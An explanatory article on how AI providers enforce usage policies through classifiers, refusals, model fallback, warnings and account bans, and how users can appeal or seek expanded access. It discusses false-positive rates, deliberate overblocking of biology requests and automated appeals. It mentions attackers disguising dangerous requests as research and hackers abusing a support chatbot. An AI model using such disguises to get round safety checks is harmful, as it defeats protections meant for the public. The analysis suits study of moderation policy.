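# Contesting AI Platform Enforcement: Appeals, Human Review and Expanded Licences

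## How AI providers restrict what users can do

Companies that offer artificial intelligence over the internet set rules for its use and enforce them. Chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT process requests on computers the provider controls, so the provider can decline a request, answer it with a weaker model or close the user's account. An enforcement decision is any act by which a provider limits a user under its rules, whether it blocks one request or locks out an entire firm.

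AI providers set out what people may use their AI for in a published usage policy. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to people chatting in its apps, developers who build products on its models, and the customers of those products. It prohibits many uses, including weapons development, fraud, and breaking into computer systems without the owner's authorisation. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) cover many of the same uses. No staff could read all the traffic these rules apply to. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 alone, according to its *System Trust and Reporting*.

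Software therefore does most of the checking, mainly through classifiers, which are automated systems that sort requests, outputs or accounts into allowed and disallowed. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes the company's classifiers as versions of Claude given special instructions or further training for the job. Several can run at once during a conversation, each detecting one type of harm. Together they must handle trillions of tokens (the word fragments a model processes and produces) while limiting both the computing power they use and their interference with harmless use. A separate check compares a digital fingerprint of each uploaded image with databases of known child sexual abuse material.

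Classifiers make mistakes. A false positive is a case that the classifier flags even though the rule is not meant to catch it, such as a chemistry student's homework question that triggers a warning about poisons.

### Refusals, blocks and weaker models

The mildest enforcement decision comes from the model itself. A model learns during training to decline some requests, and does so in conversation without a separate system. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) attributes this behaviour partly to a written set of principles, which the company calls Claude's constitution, and partly to human trainers who review answers and reinforce the better ones. The user receives a polite refusal or a partial answer, and can reply with an explanation that may change the outcome.

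In an example OpenAI published for its model GPT-5.5, a user asks for working code that demonstrates a publicly documented security flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The model may decline to write the attack code and offer a harmless version scanner instead. In a stricter outcome, the user may receive only a notice that the chat raised a possible cybersecurity risk, with advice to rephrase or apply for authorised access.

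That notice means an automated safety system blocked the request. The user can reword the request and try again, but can't contest the block within the conversation. Anthropic also has a milder measure, which it calls response steering. If a classifier detects signs that someone wants spam or malware, the company can add instructions to the text that guides the model, to change the reply without blocking it.

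Developers get the most exact record of a block. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, when a request to Claude is blocked, the program that sent it receives a normal response marked as a refusal, usually with a category and a short explanation. The five categories are cyber harm, biological harm, help with building competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, and anything else covered by the usage policy. Anthropic warns that harmless or beneficial work can also trigger the classifier in every category except the one on reasoning.

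Content the user did not type can also trigger a block. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a help page for the company's most capable public line of models, explains that the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory. A researcher who uploads a long document by someone else can be blocked because of one paragraph in it.

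A user whose request is blocked usually loses one answer and sometimes still pays for the request. Anthropic charges for blocked requests in the biology, competing-model and reasoning categories even when the user receives no output, while a cyber block that arrives before any output is free. Anthropic says it charges because doing so disrupts large-scale attempts to get round its safeguards, and because it measures few false positives in those categories. It also states in its policy that a block alone does not indicate a violation, and OpenAI tells users much the same about its safety notices.

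When a request to one of the Fable models is blocked, a less capable model often answers it instead, which is called fallback. Requests about biology, chemistry and building advanced AI models currently go to Claude Opus 5, and requests about offensive hacking techniques go to the older Opus 4.8, but attempts to extract the model's reasoning get no fallback. When the model switches, the user sees a notice, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it. The conversation stays on the weaker model until the user changes back. Changing back may not help, because the original request is still in the conversation and can trigger the same classifier again. Users can also turn switching off, in which case the conversation pauses instead.

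Fallback lowers the quality of the answers users get, and for some professions the loss is large. So many biology questions fall back that Anthropic does not currently recommend Fable for professional biology research or drug development, according to its help page.

OpenAI has also used fallback. Its *Cyber Safety* describes monitors that sent high-risk traffic from the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex to the less cyber-capable GPT-5.2. When an extra automated check holds up a request to GPT-5.6, the user can choose to wait or retry with a faster, less capable model. OpenAI says the check can also run temporarily on every request from an account, whatever the subject, if that account has recently sent many cybersecurity or biology requests that the system rates as risky.

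### Warnings and bans

A warning does not immediately restrict what a user can do. Anthropic warns users when it believes their prompts violate the usage policy. It warns business customers who connect their own software to Claude when violating behaviour across the whole account reaches certain thresholds. OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* describes a warning as a chance to change course, followed by restrictions or permanent deactivation if the violations continue. A mistaken warning is still worth contesting because OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists past and repeat violations among the factors that determine later penalties.

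After a warning, providers can limit use of the account, suspend it, or terminate it. They base these decisions more on patterns than on single messages. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries, which can reveal conduct that looks harmless one message at a time, such as an automated propaganda operation. It also compares sudden changes in an account's activity with typical use.

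It is less clear who decides to ban a user. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe a combination of automated systems and human review. According to an older Anthropic page, *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, violations trigger automated actions and reviews under set rules and thresholds, while people audit the automated systems and decide cases that need more scrutiny. OpenAI writes only that its team "may review" flagged content. In these descriptions, neither company commits to having a person review every ban before it takes effect.

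Providers also ban accounts without alleging misuse. Anthropic bans accounts created from countries it does not serve. OpenAI's listed grounds for deactivation include improper account sharing, signs that an account has been hacked, and failure to complete an identity or age check. An appeal may therefore depend on where someone lives or whether a document arrived, rather than on what they asked the AI to do.

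Users typically learn of a ban from an email or when they try to log in. Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), the company may end access without notice if it believes that a user has broken the terms, owes no refund for a subscription it terminates for a violation, and may delete the user's stored data. In practice, according to Anthropic, banned users can still log in to export their data, although the nature of the violation may restrict what they can retrieve. OpenAI promises in its *Europe Terms of Use* to make reasonable efforts to notify users before termination so that they can save their content, unless continued access would cause harm or the law forbids the notice.

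The most severe decision is to ban a whole organisation, including members who did nothing to prompt it. In April 2026 Anthropic suspended more than 60 accounts at Belo, an Argentine financial technology company. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026), the company received an email about a policy violation and a link to a Google Form for appeals. The email did not identify the rule or the conduct. Employees lost saved workflows, conversation histories and the connections between Claude and their other tools. They regained access after 15 hours, apparently because the ban had been a false positive. Belo's complaint had drawn a public outcry, and Tom's Hardware could not tell whether Anthropic reversed the ban of its own accord or because of the bad publicity. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations*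 (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes the suspension to automated safeguards, but the entry's summary is AI-generated and adds little independent evidence.

One enforcement decision can affect many people, partly because providers cannot always tell a business's users apart. A business that builds a product on an AI model often sends all its users' requests through one account, which doesn't show which user sent each request. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says that if suspicious cybersecurity activity passes a threshold and the business has not attached an identifier to each user, the whole organisation can temporarily lose access to the affected models. If it has attached identifiers, OpenAI can cut off just the user concerned, and does so only after human review and warnings. The page mentions no such review for the harsher, organisation-wide cut-off.

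### Appeals and expanded licences

A user who disagrees with an enforcement decision has two main routes. They can appeal, which means asking the provider to reconsider the decision, or apply for an expanded licence, which gives a named user standing permission, on stated conditions, to do work that the provider blocks by default. Providers use other names for these licences. Anthropic runs "verification programs" and OpenAI offers "trusted access", and both check applicants before relaxing any safeguards.

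For appeals, both companies publish the steps:

- **Anthropic.** A banned user logs in at claude.ai with the banned account and fills out a form that is available only after login. Someone whose own account is in good standing but whose organisation is on hold can click "Request a review" on the restricted-account screen. To contest a warning, the user emails the company with the account details and an explanation.
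- **OpenAI.** The user follows the appeal link in the email that announced the warning or deactivation. If that email is out of reach, there is a public web form, and anyone who has lost access without receiving an email can go through the help centre's chat. OpenAI asks for the user and organisation IDs, relevant context about the usage, and, if someone else may have taken over the account, the dates and any unauthorised charges. For a temporary cybersecurity restriction, which lasts seven days, a customer who needs access sooner contacts support.

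OpenAI commits to reversing its decision if an appeal succeeds. It also warns that it may act against people who misuse the complaints process, for example by making manifestly unfounded submissions.

Neither list contains a form for appealing a single block. Anthropic offers a "Send feedback" button and uses the reports to narrow its classifiers. OpenAI lets users give individual responses a thumbs-down. If it repeatedly blocks a clearly harmless or authorised request, it invites them to send support the exact message, the time and the request ID. Such feedback may later improve the system for everyone, but the users who send it are not guaranteed a new decision.

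Suppose a hospital hires a security tester to find out whether attackers could get into its patient records. The tester asks Claude Opus 5 to write an exploit for a flaw in the hospital's server, and a classifier flags the request. The tester could argue that this decision was wrong, because the usage policy expressly allows security testing with the system owner's authorisation. But the classifier did what Anthropic built it to do. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* lists exploit generation and penetration testing among the requests that its cyber classifiers may flag. Even if someone at the company agreed with the tester about this request, the classifier would probably flag the next one too. The tester could instead apply to the Cyber Verification Program for permission to do this kind of work, which is more useful for someone who does it every week.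 If Anthropic has already closed the tester's account by mistake, the program won't help and the tester needs to appeal.

Both routes depend on facts outside the conversation. A classifier can process the tester's claim to have the hospital's permission, but it cannot check that claim with the hospital. Anthropic sees a use for people here. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, which announces a system that sends safety flags to a business customer's own reviewers, it writes that a person who looks at a flag adds value by "confirming real misuse and clearing false positives".

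Individual users cannot count on a response when they appeal a ban. In *I was banned from Claude for scaffolding a CLAUDE.md file*, the blogger hugodaniel describes filling in Anthropic's appeal form, then writing to its support address, and hearing nothing from either. The only message that came was a credit note a few days later, refunding the subscription fee. This is one person's account, without Anthropic's side, and it cannot show how common such silence is. But it raises the question of what users lose, and which mistakes stay uncorrected, when no person reads their appeals or licence applications.

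## Errors, edge cases and deliberate overblocking

A restriction can be wrong for the person it affects in at least five ways, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

The provider may have had its facts wrong. For example, someone steals a password and uses the account to write malware, and the provider bans the owner. Or a customer's internet connection makes them appear to be in a country the provider does not serve. Arguing about the usage policy won't help these customers. They need to prove that someone else used the account or that they were in a supported country. After a suspected break-in, OpenAI asks for details that a reviewer can compare with its records, such as the last four digits of the card charged.

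In a false positive, the provider identifies the user correctly, but the classifier misjudges what they wrote. The provider can reverse the decision for that user, retrain the classifier to correct the error for everyone else, or do both.

An edge case fits the wording of a rule but not its purpose. Suppose a rule forbids compiling a file on a private person's movements, and a woman asks a chatbot to compile one on a man who is stalking her because the police want a record. A classifier that flags her request has identified it correctly. Retraining it to allow such requests would also help stalkers, who could tell the same story. She needs someone who can check the facts and has the authority to follow the rule's purpose over its wording. If her work regularly raised such cases, she would be better off with an expanded licence.

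Deliberate overblocking happens when a provider accepts that it will block some harmless requests in order to keep a safety margin. An appeal is a poor remedy for this. A reviewer can agree that the request was harmless and still uphold the block, because the provider meant to block requests like it. The user needs the provider to narrow the margin or grant an exemption from it.

Finally, the software may be broken. For example, an update might switch on a biology classifier for a model that was supposed to run without one. Engineers can fix that for everyone at once without considering each user's reasons, although somebody has to report the fault first and the company may need to restore accounts afterwards. Users may not be able to tell a fault from a correct block because both can produce the same error message.

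### Why most flags can be wrong

When harmful requests are rare, even a very accurate classifier can be wrong about most of the requests it flags.

Suppose a provider receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its classifier catches 950 of the harmful requests, but also wrongly flags 0.5% of the other 999,000, which is 4,995 requests. The classifier has sorted 99.5% of all requests correctly, but about 84% of its 5,945 flags are wrong.

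The general formula needs three quantities. Let *p* be the share of requests that are harmful, *t* the share of harmful requests that the classifier catches, and *f* the share of harmless requests that it flags. Then:

share of flags that are wrong = *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *tp*]

When *p* is small, the result depends mainly on how *f* compares with *p*. In the example, the classifier flags 0.5% of harmless requests, but only 0.1% of all requests are harmful, so wrong flags outnumber right ones by about five to one. If only 100 of the million requests were harmful, 98% of the classifier's flags would be wrong.

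The provider could make the classifier less sensitive. Suppose this cuts wrong flags to 0.1% of harmless requests, or 999, but the classifier then catches only 800 of the 1,000 harmful ones. The share of flags that are wrong drops to about 56%, while the number of missed harmful requests rises from 50 to 200. That may be a good trade for spam, but a provider may well prefer the extra wrong flags for requests that could help someone make a biological weapon.

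The harm from wrong flags also depends on what the provider does with a flag. An 84% error rate is a nuisance if a flag blocks one answer, but if every flag closed an account, most of the people who lost their accounts would have done nothing wrong.

### Biology on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic deliberately accepted more false positives when it launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It announced that most requests related to biology and chemistry would temporarily fall back to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Two months later, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) stated more bluntly that the company had intentionally blocked almost all biology queries at launch. Users could see these fallbacks, but Fortune (2026) reported that the model weakened its answers about cutting-edge AI development without telling users.

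Earlier Claude models had blocked only a narrow selection of questions related to biological weapons. Anthropic doubted that this was still enough, because it was concerned that well-resourced attackers would seek help with highly risky research and because its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test it described, on adeno-associated viruses, which doctors use to deliver gene therapies, the models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. The same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus. The most capable models beat specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained them for this task.

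Anthropic also argued that harmful and beneficial biology can look alike. For example, scientists developing a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it is meant to protect against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic said that sophisticated attackers exploit this ambiguity to pass off dangerous tasks as ordinary research. It also cited a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

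The remaining reason was speed. Anthropic estimated that the research needed for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model's general release by weeks or months. This is a fairly strong defence of the launch, because biologists still got answers from Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model. A delay would have given them nothing better and held up everyone else. But the defence weakens the longer the broad block lasts, because biologists fall further behind colleagues in other fields who can use the stronger model.

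Anthropic explained its choice with a diagram that has no numbers. Requests run from clearly benign on the left to clearly harmful on the right, and a line marks where the classifier starts to block. The safety margin is a band between the clearly benign requests and the dual-use ones (those that could serve either good or harmful ends). Requests in this band are very likely benign, but Anthropic blocks them anyway. At launch the line was far to the left, so the classifier blocked even requests that were almost certainly harmless. The August update moved the line to the right but kept the margin.

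Anthropic has not used the term "false positive" consistently. Its August announcement applies the term to blocks inside the safety margin. Its *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Fable 5.1, defines false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block" and discusses the safety margin separately. The second definition is more useful to someone deciding whether to complain, because showing that a request inside the margin was harmless does not show that the classifier made a mistake.

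### What the August update changed

Anthropic changed what the classifier blocks by rewriting its "constitution", the rules that separate allowed from blocked content. Over several weeks, it described harmless uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. It then generated new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that the classifier still generally triggered on harmful requests and dual-use research.

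Anthropic announced on 7 August 2026 that, in its own testing, the update had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. Users could now expect far fewer interruptions when they asked about lab results, symptoms or school biology, and doctors could get more help with clinical tasks. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked. According to Anthropic, the change came first to its own apps and developer platform, with the versions sold through Amazon, Google and Microsoft to follow. For a while, whether Fable answered a harmless question could depend on where the user had bought access.

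The 85% figure measures the drop in fallbacks, not the share of remaining fallbacks that are wrong. If, hypothetically, 1,000 biology requests fell back before the update, about 150 would do so afterwards, and the announcement doesn't include the number of harmless requests among them. In August, Anthropic described the figure as a cut in biology-related fallbacks generally, but its September publication *Made with Fable 5.1* describes it as a cut in how often the safeguards fire on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. A virologist whose work the classifier still blocks might notice no improvement.

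At launch, Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That average covers all subjects, so if one session in thirty concerned biology, the company could have blocked every biology session and still stayed below 5%.

### An outside test

A small outside test shows more clearly how the broad setting affected people with biology questions. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an undated report with no named author, used 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard set of exam questions for testing AI. The testers took the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects and sent each one separately through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, asking for only the letter of the answer. A script then counted the blocks.

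| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

The safeguards blocked 43 of the 120 questions, or 36%. One blocked question was about natural selection in giraffes. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions under the same conditions, so the testers' software or instructions probably did not cause the blocks.

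The 36% total depends on the mix of subjects, half of which the testers chose from biology, chemistry and medicine, so it does not estimate how often Fable 5 blocked harmless requests in everyday use. Eleven of the 43 blocks were in virology, where the testers expected them, which leaves 32 in ordinary coursework. Each subject had only 15 questions, so even with no blocks in computer security, the true rate for such questions could plausibly be as high as 18%. The testers stress that high-school biology was blocked more often than virology, but a gap of four questions could be chance. They also warn that Anthropic can change the classifier at any time, so the results apply only to when the tests were run. The classifier blocked every high-school biology question, which fits the launch setting much better than the August one.

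Anthropic had announced that it would divert most biology and chemistry requests, and the classifier did so. Most of these blocks were therefore probably not errors by the system card's definition, although the testers call them false positives and describe the pattern as a misfire. The test is better read as measuring how much harmless material the safety margin covered. A student blocked on the giraffe question would have gained little from an appeal, but the rewritten rules may well have solved the problem.

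The blocked questions in the test ended in an error message that the request appeared to violate the usage policy, and no weaker model answered them. This might have been a software fault, because according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article about independent tests of Fable 5, Claude Code automatically passed flagged prompts to Opus 4.8, and only developers who connected to the model directly got an outright refusal. The testers' settings or their version of the tool could also explain the difference. When several AI agents share a job, one such error can stop all of it. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* mentions users whose sessions stopped mid-task before the August update.

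### Later models

Anthropic has kept the main restrictions on biology in its later Fable models. Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, has the same biology safeguards as Fable 5, and Anthropic still sends questions about life-science research and development to its Opus models. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 9 November 2026) again describes strong biology safeguards and directs biomedical researchers to an access programme for Mythos, the same model with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's current help page for the Fable models adds drug design to the list of blocked subjects.

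The restrictions have also spread to the Opus line. Opus 5.5 is more capable in biology than Opus 5, so Anthropic gave it biology classifiers similar to Fable 5's. Dual-use questions to Opus 5.5 now fall back to Opus 5, which answers biology questions under older, narrower safeguards. As Anthropic makes its models better at biology, it may also stop them from answering more of biologists' questions.

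These restrictions have little effect on scientists in most fields. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* compares the two versions on a benchmark of scientific research tasks, where Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where the safeguards intervened. For protein design, it lists a score of 85.1% for Mythos 5.2 and none for Fable 5.2.

In cybersecurity, Anthropic changed the rule as well as the classifier. It said that Fable 5.1's safeguards produced 60% fewer false positives than before, partly because users could now search for software vulnerabilities, though not write code to exploit them. Some of the improvement therefore came from permitting work that Anthropic had previously meant to block. Elsewhere in the announcement, Anthropic describes the 60% more accurately as a drop in how often the safeguards interrupt an average Claude Code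 session. Anthropic also chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at hacking, and expected the safeguards to keep blocking some harmless uses.

### A recruiter's ban

Outside biology, it can be harder to tell which kind of mistake a user is facing. In the OpenAI community forum post *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, the user tanwe describes losing a ChatGPT account for "Cyber Abuse". This is only tanwe's version of events, and OpenAI has not given its side in the thread. Tanwe recruits cybersecurity staff and had pasted candidates' CVs into ChatGPT to screen them for jobs that involve testing a client's defences by attacking them. The CVs described the candidates' past work with phrases such as "exploit development" and "attack automation".

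If this account is accurate, the ban was a false positive. OpenAI's usage policy in November 2025 prohibited breaking into, damaging or destroying other people's systems or property, and named "malicious or abusive cyber activity" as an example. Summarising a CV fits neither the wording nor the purpose of that rule. The prompts alone would show that the user had asked for help reading job applications, so nobody would need to investigate the recruiter's business to recognise the error.

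The request from the security tester hired by a hospital, in the earlier example, is an edge case. OpenAI's rule, read literally, covers breaking into the hospital's server even with its permission, but the purpose of such a rule is presumably to protect owners from attacks they have not agreed to. A reviewer cannot settle the case from the prompts alone. Retraining a classifier to recognise CVs, which would help the recruiter, would not help the tester.

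The recruiter appealed, but OpenAI rejected the appeal and said that it would consider no further requests in the case. Other users had quoted the same sentence in unrelated cases, so tanwe concluded that no person had reviewed the appeal, but a reviewer who has read a file carefully can also send a standard letter. After the public post, a staff member moved the matter to a private support ticket and closed the thread, which does not record how the case ended.

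In *Account Deactivated for "Cyber Abuse"*, another forum user reports a ban on the same ground and asks for a human review, but does not say what they used ChatGPT for. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI misread harmless text, applied a rule too literally, blamed the owner of a hacked account or made the right decision.

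## Purely automated enforcement: which mistakes it can correct

The recruiter suspected that no person had read the appeal. That matters only if a person could have corrected something that software could not. The argument against relying on automation alone runs as follows:

1. Some facts that decide whether an enforcement decision is right, such as a user's authorisation, purpose or identity, are not in the data the system processes.
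2. A provider corrects a mistake caused by a missing fact only if someone can supply the fact and have it weighed.
3. A provider that relies on automation alone gives nobody that chance.
4. So those mistakes stand.

The evidence supports the first premise well, but the other two need qualifying. Most of it comes from Google accounts and Meta's Facebook and Instagram, because AI providers publish little about individual bans.

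### Facts the software does not have

Suppose 1,000 people send a chatbot the same request for an exploit, word for word. Of these, 900 are security testers with the system owner's permission and 100 are attackers. A classifier that processes only the text must treat them all alike. If it blocks the request, it wrongly blocks 900 testers, and if it allows the request, it helps 100 attackers. More training can't separate the two groups, because their texts are identical. It can only help the provider estimate the size of each group and choose the less harmful mistake.

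An automated system can make better decisions when it processes more than the text. Meta (2026) describes an AI system that stopped an account takeover after detecting a login from a new location, a changed password and profile edits, each of which looked harmless on its own. But such a system cannot verify that a hospital has authorized a test of its server if the permission exists only in a contract that the AI provider has never received.

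A Google case shows what can happen when such a fact is missing. According to The New York Times' *A dad took photos of his naked toddler for the doctor* (2022), a San Francisco father named Mark photographed his son's swollen genitals in February 2021 to track the problem, and a nurse asked for pictures before a video consultation. His phone automatically copied the photos to Google's servers, where an AI tool flagged them as possible child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Two days after he took them, Google disabled his account. He lost more than a decade of emails, contacts and photos, and because Google was also his phone carrier, he lost his number and could no longer receive the security codes he needed to log in elsewhere.

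The photos alone did not show that Mark had taken them for a doctor. He explained this in his appeal, but Google rejected the appeal within days without giving a reason. The police investigated and found that no crime had occurred. Mark sent Google their report, but Google refused again. A father in Houston lost his account in much the same way, and Google kept it closed even though a detective had cleared him after seeing his messages with the paediatrician.

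Google told the newspaper that it stood by both decisions. It said its reviewers had seen no rash or redness in Mark's photos, and that a later search of his account had found a video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark did not remember the video but thought it was probably an innocent family moment. Neither father recovered his account, according to Pixel Envy's *From 2022, on Google’s Account Locking Practices*.

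Google's human moderators had confirmed the flags, so this was not a case of automation alone. Mark had a chance to supply the missing fact, but it didn't help. The police apparently cleared him without speaking to him. The investigator could not reach him because his phone number and email no longer worked, but had obtained a search warrant for everything in his Google account. The evidence that cleared Mark may therefore have been in data Google already held, outside the photos its AI tool had flagged.

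Google changed its procedure at the end of that year. *Google changes its appeals process for accounts flagged as containing CSAM* (Hill, 2022) reported that users would be able to give more context when they appealed. Google now says that people review all newly identified material before the company acts on it. A user can appeal twice, and a Google reviewer considers any new information in the second appeal.

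A later case suggests that the chance to add context is still not enough. On 31 July 2025, Google suspended the account of Mark Russo, an independent app developer. 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* reports that Russo was building a tool to detect nude images and, to test it, had unpacked a public dataset called NudeNet into his Google Drive. The dataset holds more than 700,000 images, and more than 250 academic works had cited or used it. After Russo reported the dataset, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found child sexual abuse images in it, including more than 120 images of known or identified victims, roughly one in every 6,000 images in the dataset.

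Google's system had therefore identified the images correctly, but it had no information showing that Russo did not know they were there. He appealed the same day, named the dataset and explained that he had believed it contained only adults. Google rejected that appeal and a second one. It reinstated him months later, after 404 Media asked about the case, and conceded that its review "should have determined that the user's upload was non-malicious".

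### Correcting mistakes in bulk

The second premise doesn't account for retraining. Anthropic cut biology fallbacks by about 85% without hearing from each blocked user. It didn't need to know who was asking about giraffes, for example, because it decided that such questions were safe to answer for anyone.

Meta has also reported bulk corrections. According to SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), a Meta executive wrote in January 2025 that one or two of every ten content removals may have been mistakes. Meta later reported that its enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by about 50% between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes further progress to "more targeted deployment of automated systems". Some of the improvement probably came from Meta's decision to allow more speech, since removing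 fewer posts also means removing fewer by mistake. Errors can also spread in bulk, as when a bug briefly more than doubled Meta's false positives in the last quarter of 2025.

The legal scholar Evelyn Douek has made the broadest case for judging moderation this way. Mistakes are inevitable at this scale, so Douek (2021), in *Governing Online Speech*, asks what error rates are reasonable and which kinds of errors a platform should prefer. Douek (2022), in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, argues that guaranteeing users ever more individual review produces "accountability theatre".

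One of Douek's reasons is that the most important choices come before any individual case. A platform decides how sensitive its classifiers should be, and an appeal reviews one result without changing that setting. Another is that the people who appeal are a skewed sample. In an interview with Hendrix (2022) in *The Sunday Show*, Douek cited figures from the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions. Twenty times as many people had appealed over the removal of their own content as had appealed to get someone else's removed. Douek saw no reason to think Facebook was 20 times less accurate at taking posts down than at leaving them up. A company that learned mainly from appeals would hear far more about its excessive removals than about the harmful posts it had missed.

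Individual process also costs money and slows decisions down, and Douek told Hendrix that there was "no evidence" that more of it would necessarily make decisions more accurate. Douek proposes that platforms disclose where their errors cluster and publish annual plans for enforcing their rules. Pluralistic's *A systemic (not individual) approach to content moderation* (2022), a summary of the article, also describes a proposal for "aggregated claims", in which a reviewer would examine every adverse decision in one category of violation over a certain period. Such a review of an AI provider's bans for cyber abuse might show that the system often flags recruiters, which no single recruiter's appeal could establish.

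The main published reply, Klonick's *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* (2023), accepts much of this. It agrees that moderation is a system full of trade-offs, and that individual remedies often come too late and offer too little. But it argues that individual decisions are essential to that system, and that forcing a choice between individual and systemic approaches threatens procedural protections that users' advocates fought hard to win. The two approaches can also support each other. On the platforms Klonick studied, human decisions about flagged posts regularly changed the automated checks. In the same way, one successful appeal from a recruiter could alert a provider to the whole group.

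More fundamentally, bulk correction does not restore anyone's account by itself. A retrained classifier makes better decisions from then on, but everyone the old one banned stays banned unless the provider also reopens old cases. Aggregated claims could restore accounts if the company reversed the wrong decisions it found, but Pluralistic summarises the proposal's aim as identifying reforms to the system.

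Douek's argument is also strongest for social media posts, which lose their value quickly. Douek criticised a draft European rule that would have kept appeals open for six months, because by then "the world's moved on". Most blocked chatbot requests lose their value quickly too, because a student whose biology question is blocked will look up the answer elsewhere. This is much less true of a closed account, since Mark's emails and family photos would have been worth as much to him six months later.

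Retraining also cannot resolve the case of the 1,000 identical requests. The provider can allow them all instead of blocking them all. To help the testers but not the attackers, somebody still has to check who has permission.

### What an automated appeal would need

A machine could perhaps fill that role. Contrary to the third premise, automation can allow for new facts, because software can accept a document as easily as a complaint. A language model could read the tester's contract with the hospital, compare its dates and scope with the blocked request, and lift the restriction.

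To do this reliably, the system would have to check the contract at its source, because an attacker can forge one. It might contact the hospital at an address it had found independently, or verify a digital signature. It would need the authority to reverse the decision and to follow a rule's purpose when the wording conflicts with it. It should also differ from the system that made the first decision, since the same model given the same text may well repeat its mistake. Finally, the provider would have to test it on appeals whose correct outcome was known, including some with forged evidence.

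Some missing facts are easier to check than others. The provider's own login records may be enough to establish whether an account was stolen, so an automated appeal could plausibly work well in those cases. A user's purpose is much harder to verify, because often the only evidence is the user's word.

Meta has come closest to trying purely automated enforcement in public. In March 2026 it expanded an AI support assistant that helps users find out why their content was removed and how to appeal, typically responding in under five seconds. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that Meta also said that month that AI would take on more of the appeals themselves. Meta's own announcement lists appeals against disabled accounts among the decisions in which people will "continue to play a key role". These statements are compatible, since people could play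 a key role without reading every appeal.

Meta's figures are not enough to show whether automated appeals work. A spokesman told the New York Times that the company's new moderation tools made 13% fewer mistakes than its human staff and caught 10% more violations. Those numbers measure how well the tools find violations, and a tool can be good at that without being able to weigh a user's evidence. Meta also says most people who gave feedback on the assistant reported a positive experience, but many of them may only have wanted to reset a password.

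Jasmine Ault of Toronto had a much worse experience. In September 2026 Meta shut down her Facebook and Instagram accounts. SmarterArticles, drawing on Canadian news reports, writes that Meta closed her case within minutes of her appeal and barred her from appealing again. She then paid US$14.99 for a subscription she believed included human support, but it connected her to another chatbot, which closed her ticket. Ault had found a record of suspicious login attempts and suspected that someone had tried to hack her. Nobody outside Meta knows whether the ban was wrong, but an appeal should consider new information of this kind, and she found no way to get an answer about it.

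AI providers receive similar complaints. In *Reports of Widespread False-Positive Account Suspensions*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, cucumberEl says that every appeal against a ChatGPT suspension brought only an automated reply. A staff member then took up the case. The complaint is unverified.

Even regulators' data may not show which platforms rely on automation alone. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) cites earlier studies of the records that platforms must file under EU law. X, Facebook and Instagram disclosed heavy use of solely automated moderation in their own reports, but their entries in a public database described the corresponding actions as not fully automated.

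An appeal system with the power to restore accounts would also attract attackers. According to Constantin, hackers used Meta's customer-service chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts in May 2026. No major provider appears to have published a test showing that an automated appeal can weigh new evidence accurately and withstand such abuse. The third premise is therefore too strong as a claim about what software can do, but it fairly describes what providers have demonstrated so far.

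### Why companies automate

Companies have good reasons to automate enforcement anyway, starting with scale. Trujillo and colleagues counted 630 million moderation decisions that eight social media platforms reported to the EU database for the second half of 2025, or about 40 every second. If a person spent 30 seconds on each, the work would occupy nearly 6,000 full-time reviewers for those six months. The count includes only cases in which a platform acted, and the platforms had to screen far more material to find them.

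Speed matters because harm can occur before a person reviews a case. Meta says that in early tests its newer systems found and stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. They also work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. Meta also reports that the systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta chose which early results to publish, so they may not be typical, but replacing software with people would not necessarily reduce errors.

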